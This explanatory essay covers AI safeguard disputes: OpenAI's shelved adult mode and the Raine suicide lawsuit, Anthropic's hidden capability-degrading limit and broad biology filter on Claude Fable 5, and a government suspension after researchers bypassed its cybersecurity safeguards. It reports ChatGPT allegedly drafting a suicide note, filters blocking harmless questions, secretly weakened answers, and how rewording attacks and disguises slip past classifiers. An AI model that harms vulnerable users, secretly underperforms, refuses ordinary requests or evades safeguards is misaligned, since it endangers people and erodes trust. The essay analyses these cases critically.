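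OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again to work on things that mattered to more users. On March 25 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely and would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In early September the feature had no launch date and the limits on erotica still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

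### Who decided

Altman announced the relaxation, and it isn't publicly known who else had approved it. The people running ChatGPT had a reason to want it. In his "Code Orange" message that October, Turley told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, and the attached memo set a target of increasing daily users by 5%.

Altman had said that ChatGPT would act like a friend only for people who wanted it to, "not because we are usage-maxxing". The memo doesn't prove him wrong, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that it mentioned relaxing the restrictions. But a company that has just told its staff to raise daily use is badly placed to judge whether a more lovable chatbot is safe.

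OpenAI said it would ask its council of eight outside experts on wellbeing and AI how erotica might affect users, but only after Altman had promised the feature and named a month for its release. The council unanimously warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly get access. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI kept working on the feature, so the council evidently had no veto.

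By the time OpenAI gave up the project, employees were questioning whether it fitted the company's mission, and investors thought the risk was too high for the reward, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, which is plausible because the project had continued despite the council's objection. But OpenAI was also closing its video app Sora that week and shifting towards tools for businesses, and it had just told investors that lawsuits over users' deaths were among the top risks to its business. None of these accounts identifies who made the final decision or mentions OpenAI's formal safety bodies.

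### The case for letting adults choose

When people objected to the plan, Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He had a point. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a restriction on everybody burdens more than 1,400 others for each user who does. Adults can buy explicit novels without a psychological assessment, and it is hard to see why the same scene is more dangerous when a chatbot writes it. People who want a sexual chatbot can already get one from Replika or xAI.

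OpenAI's staff had argued about this years earlier, when Replika ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought it was too risky for vulnerable users, while some colleagues said adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content in 2021.

The argument from autonomy is much stronger for fiction than for companionship. The council worried mostly about dependence, and a short story about two strangers on a train is unlikely to create much of that. A character who remembers the user's day and says it desires them might. OpenAI could have offered explicit fiction to adults who proved their age and held back sexual role-play until it knew more. (The boundary would be messy, since users can easily turn a story into a conversation.)

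Letting users choose also protects them less when the product affects their judgement, as a flattering chatbot can. Making the friendly personality optional spares people who dislike it, but the people most likely to become attached to it are also the most likely to choose it.

Since August 18, 2026, OpenAI has had a separate version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17, with tighter limits on self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) calls this an admission that the company could switch off harmful features for adults and chooses not to. This conclusion is hasty, because a limit that suits a 14-year-old can be insulting to a 40-year-old. But OpenAI also stops the teen version from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user, and most adults would lose very little if their version had the same limit.

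The teen version has not yet resolved the concern about minors either. Common Sense Media found that it failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

### What evidence would have been enough

A staggered trial, like the one that would have suited GPT-4o's retirement, could also have tested the friendlier personality. Half of the people who asked for it would get it a few months after the rest, and OpenAI would count signs of distress or unhealthy attachment in each group. With the formula used earlier for A/B tests, detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.165% takes about 1.1 million users in each group. Together, the two groups would be less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Errors in the flagging system would increase the number of users needed. The trial would expose people only to risks that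 OpenAI was already planning to let them take.

The company also needed to measure how the restrictions affected users who were not in distress. Altman said they had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable to "many users who had no mental health problems", but he gave no number. OpenAI estimated how many people showed signs of distress, but it does not seem to have published how often its safeguards interrupted people who were fine.

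Some safeguards may barely affect ordinary users. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time. Users in its internal tests had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. There is no good reason to relax a protection like that. A safeguard that makes the model offer a helpline number whenever someone mentions a sad film is a better candidate for relaxing.

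Allowing erotica required stronger evidence because children might gain access to it. At a minimum, OpenAI should have known how often its age checks mistook minors for adults and adults for minors, and had some months of data on adults' attachment to ChatGPT. In March 2026, OpenAI said it would do the research before deciding. That was the right order, but OpenAI committed to it five months after announcing the plan to allow erotica.

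### Had OpenAI already weakened its rules on suicide?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself on April 11, 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT about suicide. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They amended the suit on October 22, eight days after Altman's post, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, and did so to keep users engaged.

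The published documents support part of this.

| Version | On helping with self-harm | On staying in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts it | Not covered in the passage the family cites |
| May 2024 Model Spec | Must not encourage or enable it | Should not change or quit the conversation |
| February 2025 | Same ban, in a chapter on "risky situations" | Should never change or quit |
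| October 2025 | Same ban, extended to delusions and mania | Should never change or quit |

The instruction to keep talking was a real change, and OpenAI made it more emphatic in February 2025, two months before Adam died. The complaint is also right that self-harm is not on that version's list of disallowed content.

But the complaint overstates what OpenAI removed. The 2022 passage tells the model to refuse requests for "inappropriate content", and Fortune (2023) described it the same way. It does not clearly tell the model to refuse someone who says they feel suicidal. OpenAI also kept its ban on enabling self-harm. The February 2025 version gave the ban platform-level authority, which ranks above developer and user instructions, and still used a question about suicide methods as an example of what to refuse (OpenAI, 2025). The family's lawyers acknowledge the ban but call it ineffective.

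It is also uncertain how much the documents affected the model Adam used. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it had not yet used the Model Spec in that form, though it had based parts of the Spec on existing training guidance. GPT-4o came out five days later. According to the complaint, ChatGPT was already giving Adam information about methods in January 2025, before the February revision.

If the complaint quotes the chats accurately, ChatGPT offered to draft a suicide note and gave technical advice on the method Adam used. Every published version of the Model Spec forbids both, so the model probably failed to follow its rules. OpenAI has admitted that its safety training can degrade in long conversations, and the complaint cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly only 73.5% of the time in tests with several turns.

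The instruction to keep talking could still have contributed. If a model becomes less reliable as a conversation goes on, telling it to keep talking gives it more chances to fail. But someone in crisis who confides in a chatbot and gets "I can't answer that" may feel rejected, and OpenAI kept the instruction after working with the clinicians. In September 2025, a group of other clinicians recommended a compromise in which ChatGPT would immediately say that it isn't human and can't provide the support needed, then direct the person to someone who can. The Raines want OpenAI to restore a firm refusal. Neither side has published a comparison of how the different approaches affect people in crisis.

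OpenAI denied liability in its November 2025 court answer. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safeguards, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. TIME reported that the family's lawyers will have to prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. In March 2026, The Next Web counted the case among at least eight in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT contributed to a death.

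Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on October 16, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. On October 14, a year to the day after Altman's post, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of the accusations in these cases resemble those that Meta settled with the states in August over teenagers and social media.

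## Claude Fable 5's filters: a hidden limit made visible and a biology filter narrowed

After Altman's post, outsiders could not tell which of ChatGPT's restrictions OpenAI had relaxed. Anthropic, by contrast, described a new restriction fairly precisely in June 2026, and many AI researchers were furious about it. Within two days, Anthropic reversed the part they hated most. In August, on its own schedule, it also narrowed a filter that had been blocking harmless biology questions.

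Both safeguards belonged to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9 as its most capable generally available model. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but it has more safeguards. If classifiers detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by training on its answers (distillation), the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

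### A limit users would not see

One safeguard worked differently, by making Fable 5's answers worse without notifying the user. Anthropic wrote that it would apply this limit to requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", such as building the infrastructure that trains large models or designing AI chips. It disclosed the safeguard on page 13 of the 319-page system card, the safety document it publishes with each major model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

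Willison (2026) quoted the original passage, in which Anthropic gave three examples of how it might weaken an answer. Prompt modification changes the text the model reads. A steering vector is a set of numbers that engineers add to the model's internal calculations while it writes, to push it towards or away from some behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights that a company can switch on for particular requests. Anthropic could use any of these to weaken one answer without changing the model for everyone else.

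Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could still be large. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, the limit would affect up to 30% of their requests, but if they sent 1%, it would affect at most 3%. The estimate doesn't show how often the safeguard would act by mistake.

### What people objected to

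*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) drew attention to the passage on launch day. Ready runs a small travel app and trains some of its AI components himself. He wrote that if Claude gave him bad advice about one of them, he could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect. He also pointed out that ordinary software companies now use techniques that only AI labs used a few years ago, so they could not be sure whether the policy covered them.

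This objection holds even if the limit rarely applied, because anyone who got a disappointing answer about machine learning had reason to suspect the limit was the cause. Academics who test models similarly worried that the limit could distort their results without their knowledge.

The hidden limit could also leave users worse off than a visible block. When a request visibly falls back to Opus, the user knows which model answered and can take the question elsewhere. Under the hidden limit, the user might have received a worse answer than Opus would have given, at about twice the price. The blogger mkotlikov called this "premium rates for degraded output" in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*.

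Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He accepted that Anthropic had the right to use the visible filters, and asked why it had not built a visible filter for AI research too.

Other critics doubted the motive. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs use safety hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

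Anthropic said it was concerned that Claude might help other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. That is a real safety concern, but the limit also protects Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. Howard proposed the reverse, where everyone except the leading lab could use its top model for frontier work. He thought this would stop the frontier from advancing, but it would do so only until a rival caught up.

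Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) examined the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. Meanwhile, Anthropic had built a safeguard that deliberately and secretly gave some of those developers worse help. A rival that noticed Claude performing oddly would therefore have struggled to tell a dangerous fault in the model from company policy.

### Why Anthropic hid it

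Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time (reproduced in Willison, 2026). A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let the company launch quickly with very few false positives.

An invented example shows why probing matters. Suppose that someone rewords a forbidden request again and again, and each version has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter. After 45 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is

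1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 90%

With a visible filter, the person also knows which rewording worked, because its answer comes without a notice, whereas a hidden limit leaves them to work out which of 45 plausible answers are sound. For a chip design, that might take weeks. To make the visible filter comparably safe, the company has to catch far more of the rewordings. If only 0.5% got through, a person making 45 attempts would have about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once. But a filter broad enough to catch nearly every disguised request will also catch many legitimate requests that look similar.

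The argument is sound but incomplete, because secrecy would probably have worked least well against the organisations Anthropic most wanted to stop. Anthropic had announced that the limit existed, and a well-funded lab could run the same tasks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and compare the results. A start-up with two engineers would be much less likely to do that.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted Anthropic's reasoning about probing but thought the company was wrong to focus on minimising the number of requests it weakened. He argued that if 3% of requests now came from people worried about hidden sabotage, that would be far worse than openly downgrading 0.3% of requests, which is ten times as many as the hidden limit affected. His percentages were guesses, but the comparison is useful because a hidden filter can harm everyone who thinks it might apply to them, while a visible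 one mostly harms the people it blocks.

He also said in Anthropic's defence that every AI company trains its models to hold back in ways users can't see. Few people object when a chatbot tones down a violent story. But a programmer usually can't tell from reading code for a large training run whether it is as good as the model could make it, and may spend a lot of money finding out.

### The reversal, and what stayed

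Late on Wednesday, June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. The company apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." In its statements, made through a spokesperson and its developer account on X, it did not name the person who had approved the hidden limit or the person who had reversed it.

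Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and recorded the change in a changelog at the front, which is better than silently replacing the text. But it removed the 0.03% estimate from the section on the safeguard and gave no new figure, so readers of the current card cannot tell how much traffic the visible version affects.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself, partly on the grounds that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported a further reason, that foreign adversaries might use Claude to optimise their chips and erode an American advantage. The current list of restricted tasks, on Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, fits that reason. It includes writing low-level software for "certain non-standard chips", which was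 not among the examples in the original card.

Willison welcomed Anthropic's decision to make the limit visible but wanted the company to drop the whole category. Lambert praised the speed of the change but said the change did not fully repair trust. Mowshowitz gave the reversal an A+ because Anthropic had not first tried to defend the mistake in public, and gave Anthropic's explanation a B-.

Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. By September, according to the help page, AI development was one of the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates, along with biology and distillation. This could mean a visible filter did not have to be very broad after all. But Anthropic gave no rates, and the lowest rates on Fable 5 might still be high.

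Anthropic also bills customers when a classifier in one of those three categories blocks a request before Claude has written anything. The charge is meant to discourage probing and "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". Blocks in other categories are free at that stage. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts has to pay for all of them. The charge also applies to a biologist whose harmless request is wrongly blocked, though the amounts are usually small.

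### Why Fable 5 launched with almost no biology

Anthropic had tested whether the model could replace scarce scientific expertise. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, designed ways to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. According to Mowshowitz's summary, generalists led the two best teams, and the model cut the work from 580 hours to 16. Six teams are too few to prove that expertise no longer matters, but the result was worrying because a model that can make up for missing expertise in defending a crop could do the same for someone planning an attack.

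Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its formal threshold for help with novel biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It added the broad biology classifier anyway. Because the model had not met the threshold, adding the classifier was a judgement call, and so was the later decision to narrow it.

The filter was very broad. The day after launch, Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a downgrade, although the question worked normally soon after. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, saw downgrades on about 8% of tasks in a general set, most of them science questions.

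Anthropic's alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it built a better filter. Mowshowitz thought releasing it with the broad filter was an easy choice, because people could still use Opus and the filter only sent them back to it some of the time. That is right for a biology student, who lost nothing they had before the launch. It is a weaker defence of the hidden limit, because users might have chosen Opus if Anthropic had told them what was happening.

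### How the biology classifier works

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff first write a set of rules, which they call a constitution, about which biology content the classifier should block and which it should allow. They develop training examples from the rules and train the classifier on them. The classifier checks the model's answers and everything the model reads, including requests, files and search results, so a user can trigger a block with a document they haven't read closely.

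The classifier is meant to stop clearly harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve either medicine or weapons. For example, growing a dangerous virus is a step in making some vaccines. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but close to the kinds it means to stop. It calls these requests the safety margin.

The margin exists because classifiers make mistakes and people try to fool them. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), with its cybersecurity filter as the example, that many jailbreaks get a request only slightly past the boundary. If the margin is wide, whatever gets through is probably still harmless. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier launch.

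Suppose the classifier scores how dangerous each request is from 0 to 100, and requests with a true score of 60 or more are dangerous. A clever disguise lowers a request's score by 25 points. If the company blocks everything that scores 30 or more, disguised requests get through only if their true score is below 55, so nothing dangerous passes. If the company raises the cutoff to 50 to block fewer students, disguised requests with true scores below 75 get through, including some dangerous ones. But if it also trains a better classifier, whose scores the disguise lowers by only 8 points, the limit drops to 58 and the wider access is safe again.

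A company can therefore narrow a filter safely if the classifier improves enough to make up for the smaller margin. Anthropic says its classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

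Anthropic announced the new version on August 7, 59 days after the launch. Users had no access to Fable 5 for 19 of those days because of a government order. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services got the update later.

People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork gained most, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical tasks. Professional researchers gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, now the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic still advised against using Fable 5 for drug development. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program that gives vetted professionals looser safeguards on several Claude models.

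### The figure Anthropic left out

Fallbacks include harmful requests that the filter was right to stop, so an 85% cut in fallbacks is not the same as an 85% cut in mistakes. A worse filter that blocked less would also produce fewer fallbacks. Because harmless questions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, the total would look almost the same whether the new classifier caught every dangerous request or missed half of them.

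Suppose, as a made-up example, that users send 10 million harmless biology requests and the old filter blocks 5% of them, or 500,000. An 85% cut leaves 75,000 blocked, so Fable 5 can fully help with 425,000 more. The real gain may have been much larger, since Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. If the old filter blocked 90% of harmless requests, the same cut would reduce blocked requests from 9 million to 1.35 million.

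How many extra missed dangerous requests would cancel the smaller gain? That depends on how much worse a miss is than a false positive. If one miss does r times as much expected harm as one needless block, the break-even number is

extra misses = 425,000 / r

| One miss is as bad as | Extra misses that cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| 1,000 needless blocks | 425 |
| 100,000 needless blocks | About 4 |
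| 1 million needless blocks | Fewer than 1 |

A large r seems reasonable here. A needless block does little harm, because Opus 5 still answers and can explain cell division well. Most misses would also do no harm, since one useful answer is not enough to make a weapon. But a very small chance of a catastrophe can outweigh the harm from many needless blocks.

To use the table, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous requests Fable 5 receives and how often each version of the classifier misses them. If Fable 5 received 1,000 dangerous requests in the same period and the miss rate rose from 1% to 2%, the classifier would miss ten more. The update would then be worthwhile only if a miss was less than 42,500 times as bad as a needless block. If the miss rate stayed the same or fell, the update would be worthwhile whatever the value of r.

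Anthropic did not publish a miss rate for either version, so "generally trigger" could mean 90% of the time or 99.9%. The company did report such a figure in June, when it said that its retrained cybersecurity classifier blocked one known bypass more than 99% of the time. It could have published a figure for biology without revealing the test questions, and so without helping an attacker much.

To be 95% confident that a classifier misses fewer than one dangerous request in 1,000, a company would have to test it on about 3,000 representative dangerous requests and find no misses. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of request tested. Someone who finds a way to disguise dangerous requests can reuse it for every step of a project, so the average miss rate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. Anthropic would also need to report how well the new filter held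 up when skilled people spent days trying to break it.

This doesn't make the August update a mistake, since many of the blocks it removed were absurd and Anthropic kept the restrictions on the most sensitive work. It was also a more careful way to loosen a safeguard than Altman's promise about ChatGPT, because Anthropic built the replacement before announcing the change and described which uses it would newly allow. But outsiders have to take the company's word for the safety part of the result.

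### Anger in June, testing in August

Anthropic made the June change because people were angry, and it didn't need a long study to see that their complaint was reasonable. They said they could no longer trust the answers, and their anger was itself good evidence that they had lost trust. The main technical drawback of the change was that the filter might block more harmless requests.

Complaints would have been a poor reason to narrow the biology filter, because the company could not learn from them what a narrower filter would let through. It had to test a new classifier to find out, and two months is not an unreasonable time for that.

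The two filters also affected different people. The hidden limit offended AI researchers with large audiences, some of whom journalists regularly quoted. Patients trying to understand a blood test are a much larger group, but they have less influence over an AI company. Adding a notice is far easier than retraining a classifier, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic simply listened to the louder group. Still, a company that waits for public anger will hear much sooner about faults that affect people with large audiences.

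The anger in June also depended on Anthropic's own disclosure, since Ready and the others were reacting to a paragraph in the system card. Users could not have complained about particular weakened answers, because the limit was designed to go unnoticed. If Anthropic had left that paragraph out, it would probably have avoided the backlash, and the hidden limit might still be in place.

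## Claude Fable 5 suspended after a government order

Two days after agreeing to make Fable 5's hidden limit visible, Anthropic switched off the whole model, this time because the US government forced it to. On June 12, 2026, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on July 1 with a stricter filter, although it maintained that weaker models could do everything the researchers had shown.

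### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about the bypass first, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did so that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, but the government restricted only Anthropic's.

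Amazon has said little in public. Its spokesperson said governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked for feedback on the model. At least five other companies called officials before the shutdown, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

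Accounts of Friday, June 12 conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was called at 1 p.m. Eastern and given 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Anthropic says it explained why the finding was minor. Both sides may be describing the same conversations, since an official who wants a model withdrawn could easily hear that explanation as a refusal.

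The order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The order therefore applied to a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco as well as to a customer in Paris, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

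To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know which of its users were American. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that cloud services don't ask for nationality when someone registers, and that people can easily disguise their location. Even accurate location data would not distinguish foreigners living in the United States from Americans. Anthropic might eventually have been able to check passports, but the order took effect immediately, so the company suspended both models for everyone and left its other models running.

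The restriction on staff could have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such controls might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic's foreign employees waited two weeks for permission to use Mythos 5 again.

It is also odd that the order covered Mythos 5, because Amazon had found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to begin with, and only vetted partners could use it. Earlier disagreements may explain this. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when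 the government asked. According to the same Post report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding may therefore have prompted an order that some officials already wanted.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws and found that its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. At least eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

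Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer, but she read the researchers' own document rather than Anthropic's summary.

This evidence shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but it is weaker evidence that the technique could uncover only easy ones. Suppose weaker models find all six flaws listed in a report. Even if those six are a random sample of the flaws the technique can uncover, as many as 39% of all such flaws might be beyond weaker models, at the usual 95% confidence level (0.61⁶ is about 0.05). Someone would have to use the technique on much harder targets to settle the question.

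Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be a significant concession, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order. However, the quotation comes from Anthropic and describes the safeguards as a whole.

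Anthropic's first account also made the bypass sound slightly milder than its later one. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, mentioned "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but no exploit code. Anthropic disclosed the code on June 30 and called the bypass a borderline case involving routine defensive work. But when it later listed what Fable 5's filters should stop, it put exploit development under "high-risk dual use", two categories above ordinary debugging. The code was probably harmless if Haiku could write it too, but the filters seem to have let through a kind of output Anthropic meant them to block.

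### The case for acting quickly

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so only safeguards kept ordinary Fable users from using what Anthropic considered the best hacking model in the world. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, because someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch and the next person might get much further.

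That fear was just as reasonable before the launch. Anthropic had said from the start that some jailbreaks would work. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the June 9 release and that the government had not objected.

The government has explained its decision only in general terms. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no evidence that this was happening. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done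 the analysis, Kessler said CAISI was responsible for such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). The department does not appear to have published one. The letter came about a day after Jassy's call, so officials had little time to assess the bypass itself, though they had been studying Mythos for longer.

A government can be right to act before it has good evidence. Suppose users lose 10 units of benefit a day during a suspension, and a bypass does 50 units of harm a day if it is dangerous. Users lose the 10 units whether or not the bypass is dangerous, so officials should suspend the model if the chance of danger is above 10 / 50, or 20% (ignoring any disruption from switching the model off and on). If they put the chance at 25% on Friday night, they should suspend the model. If tests over the next few days bring it down to 5%, they should restore the model.

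The first weekend of the suspension is much easier to defend than the rest. Anthropic said on June 12 that it had already found the same level of capability in other public models. Officials had good reason not to take the company's word for this, but CAISI could probably have repeated the comparison within days. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, and the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no one knows how to build.

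A less drastic option probably existed. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and it could perhaps have done the same with cybersecurity for a few weeks while it improved the filter. That would have frustrated programmers without affecting other users. A licence requirement based on nationality ruled this out because it covered everything foreigners used the model for, not only cybersecurity.

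### A disputed use of export law

The US government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal basis was plausible, and clearest for the model's weights. But Fable 5's users never receive its weights. They send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back, and export controls have not traditionally covered that kind of remote service. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

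Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet restricted foreigners of every nationality. The government could argue that access to a model amounts to access to its technology, because a rival can train a copy on its answers. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

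Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An export attorney sets out a more favourable reading in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On that reading, if officials thought a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later.

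The government's dispute with Anthropic made the order harder to trust. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the new controls. These facts don't prove that the order was a punishment, but the government could have made that suspicion much less plausible by publishing its evidence. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later.

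### How the models came back

The government let the more dangerous model, Mythos 5, return first. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give it to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the models, since they could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

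On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. He kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

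Anthropic gave more detail about its side of the arrangement. Before it broadly releases a model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give selected government partners early access to the model and its safeguards. It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research and help develop a voluntary industry standard. These commitments don't formally give the government a veto over releases, but Anthropic now knows that officials may order a model suspended if they are unhappy with it.

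The company had also trained a new cybersecurity classifier while working with the government. It blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same flaws, so if its tests are right, the classifier does little to stop anyone from finding them. It may do more against variations of the technique that could expose something worse, but Anthropic gave no figure for those.

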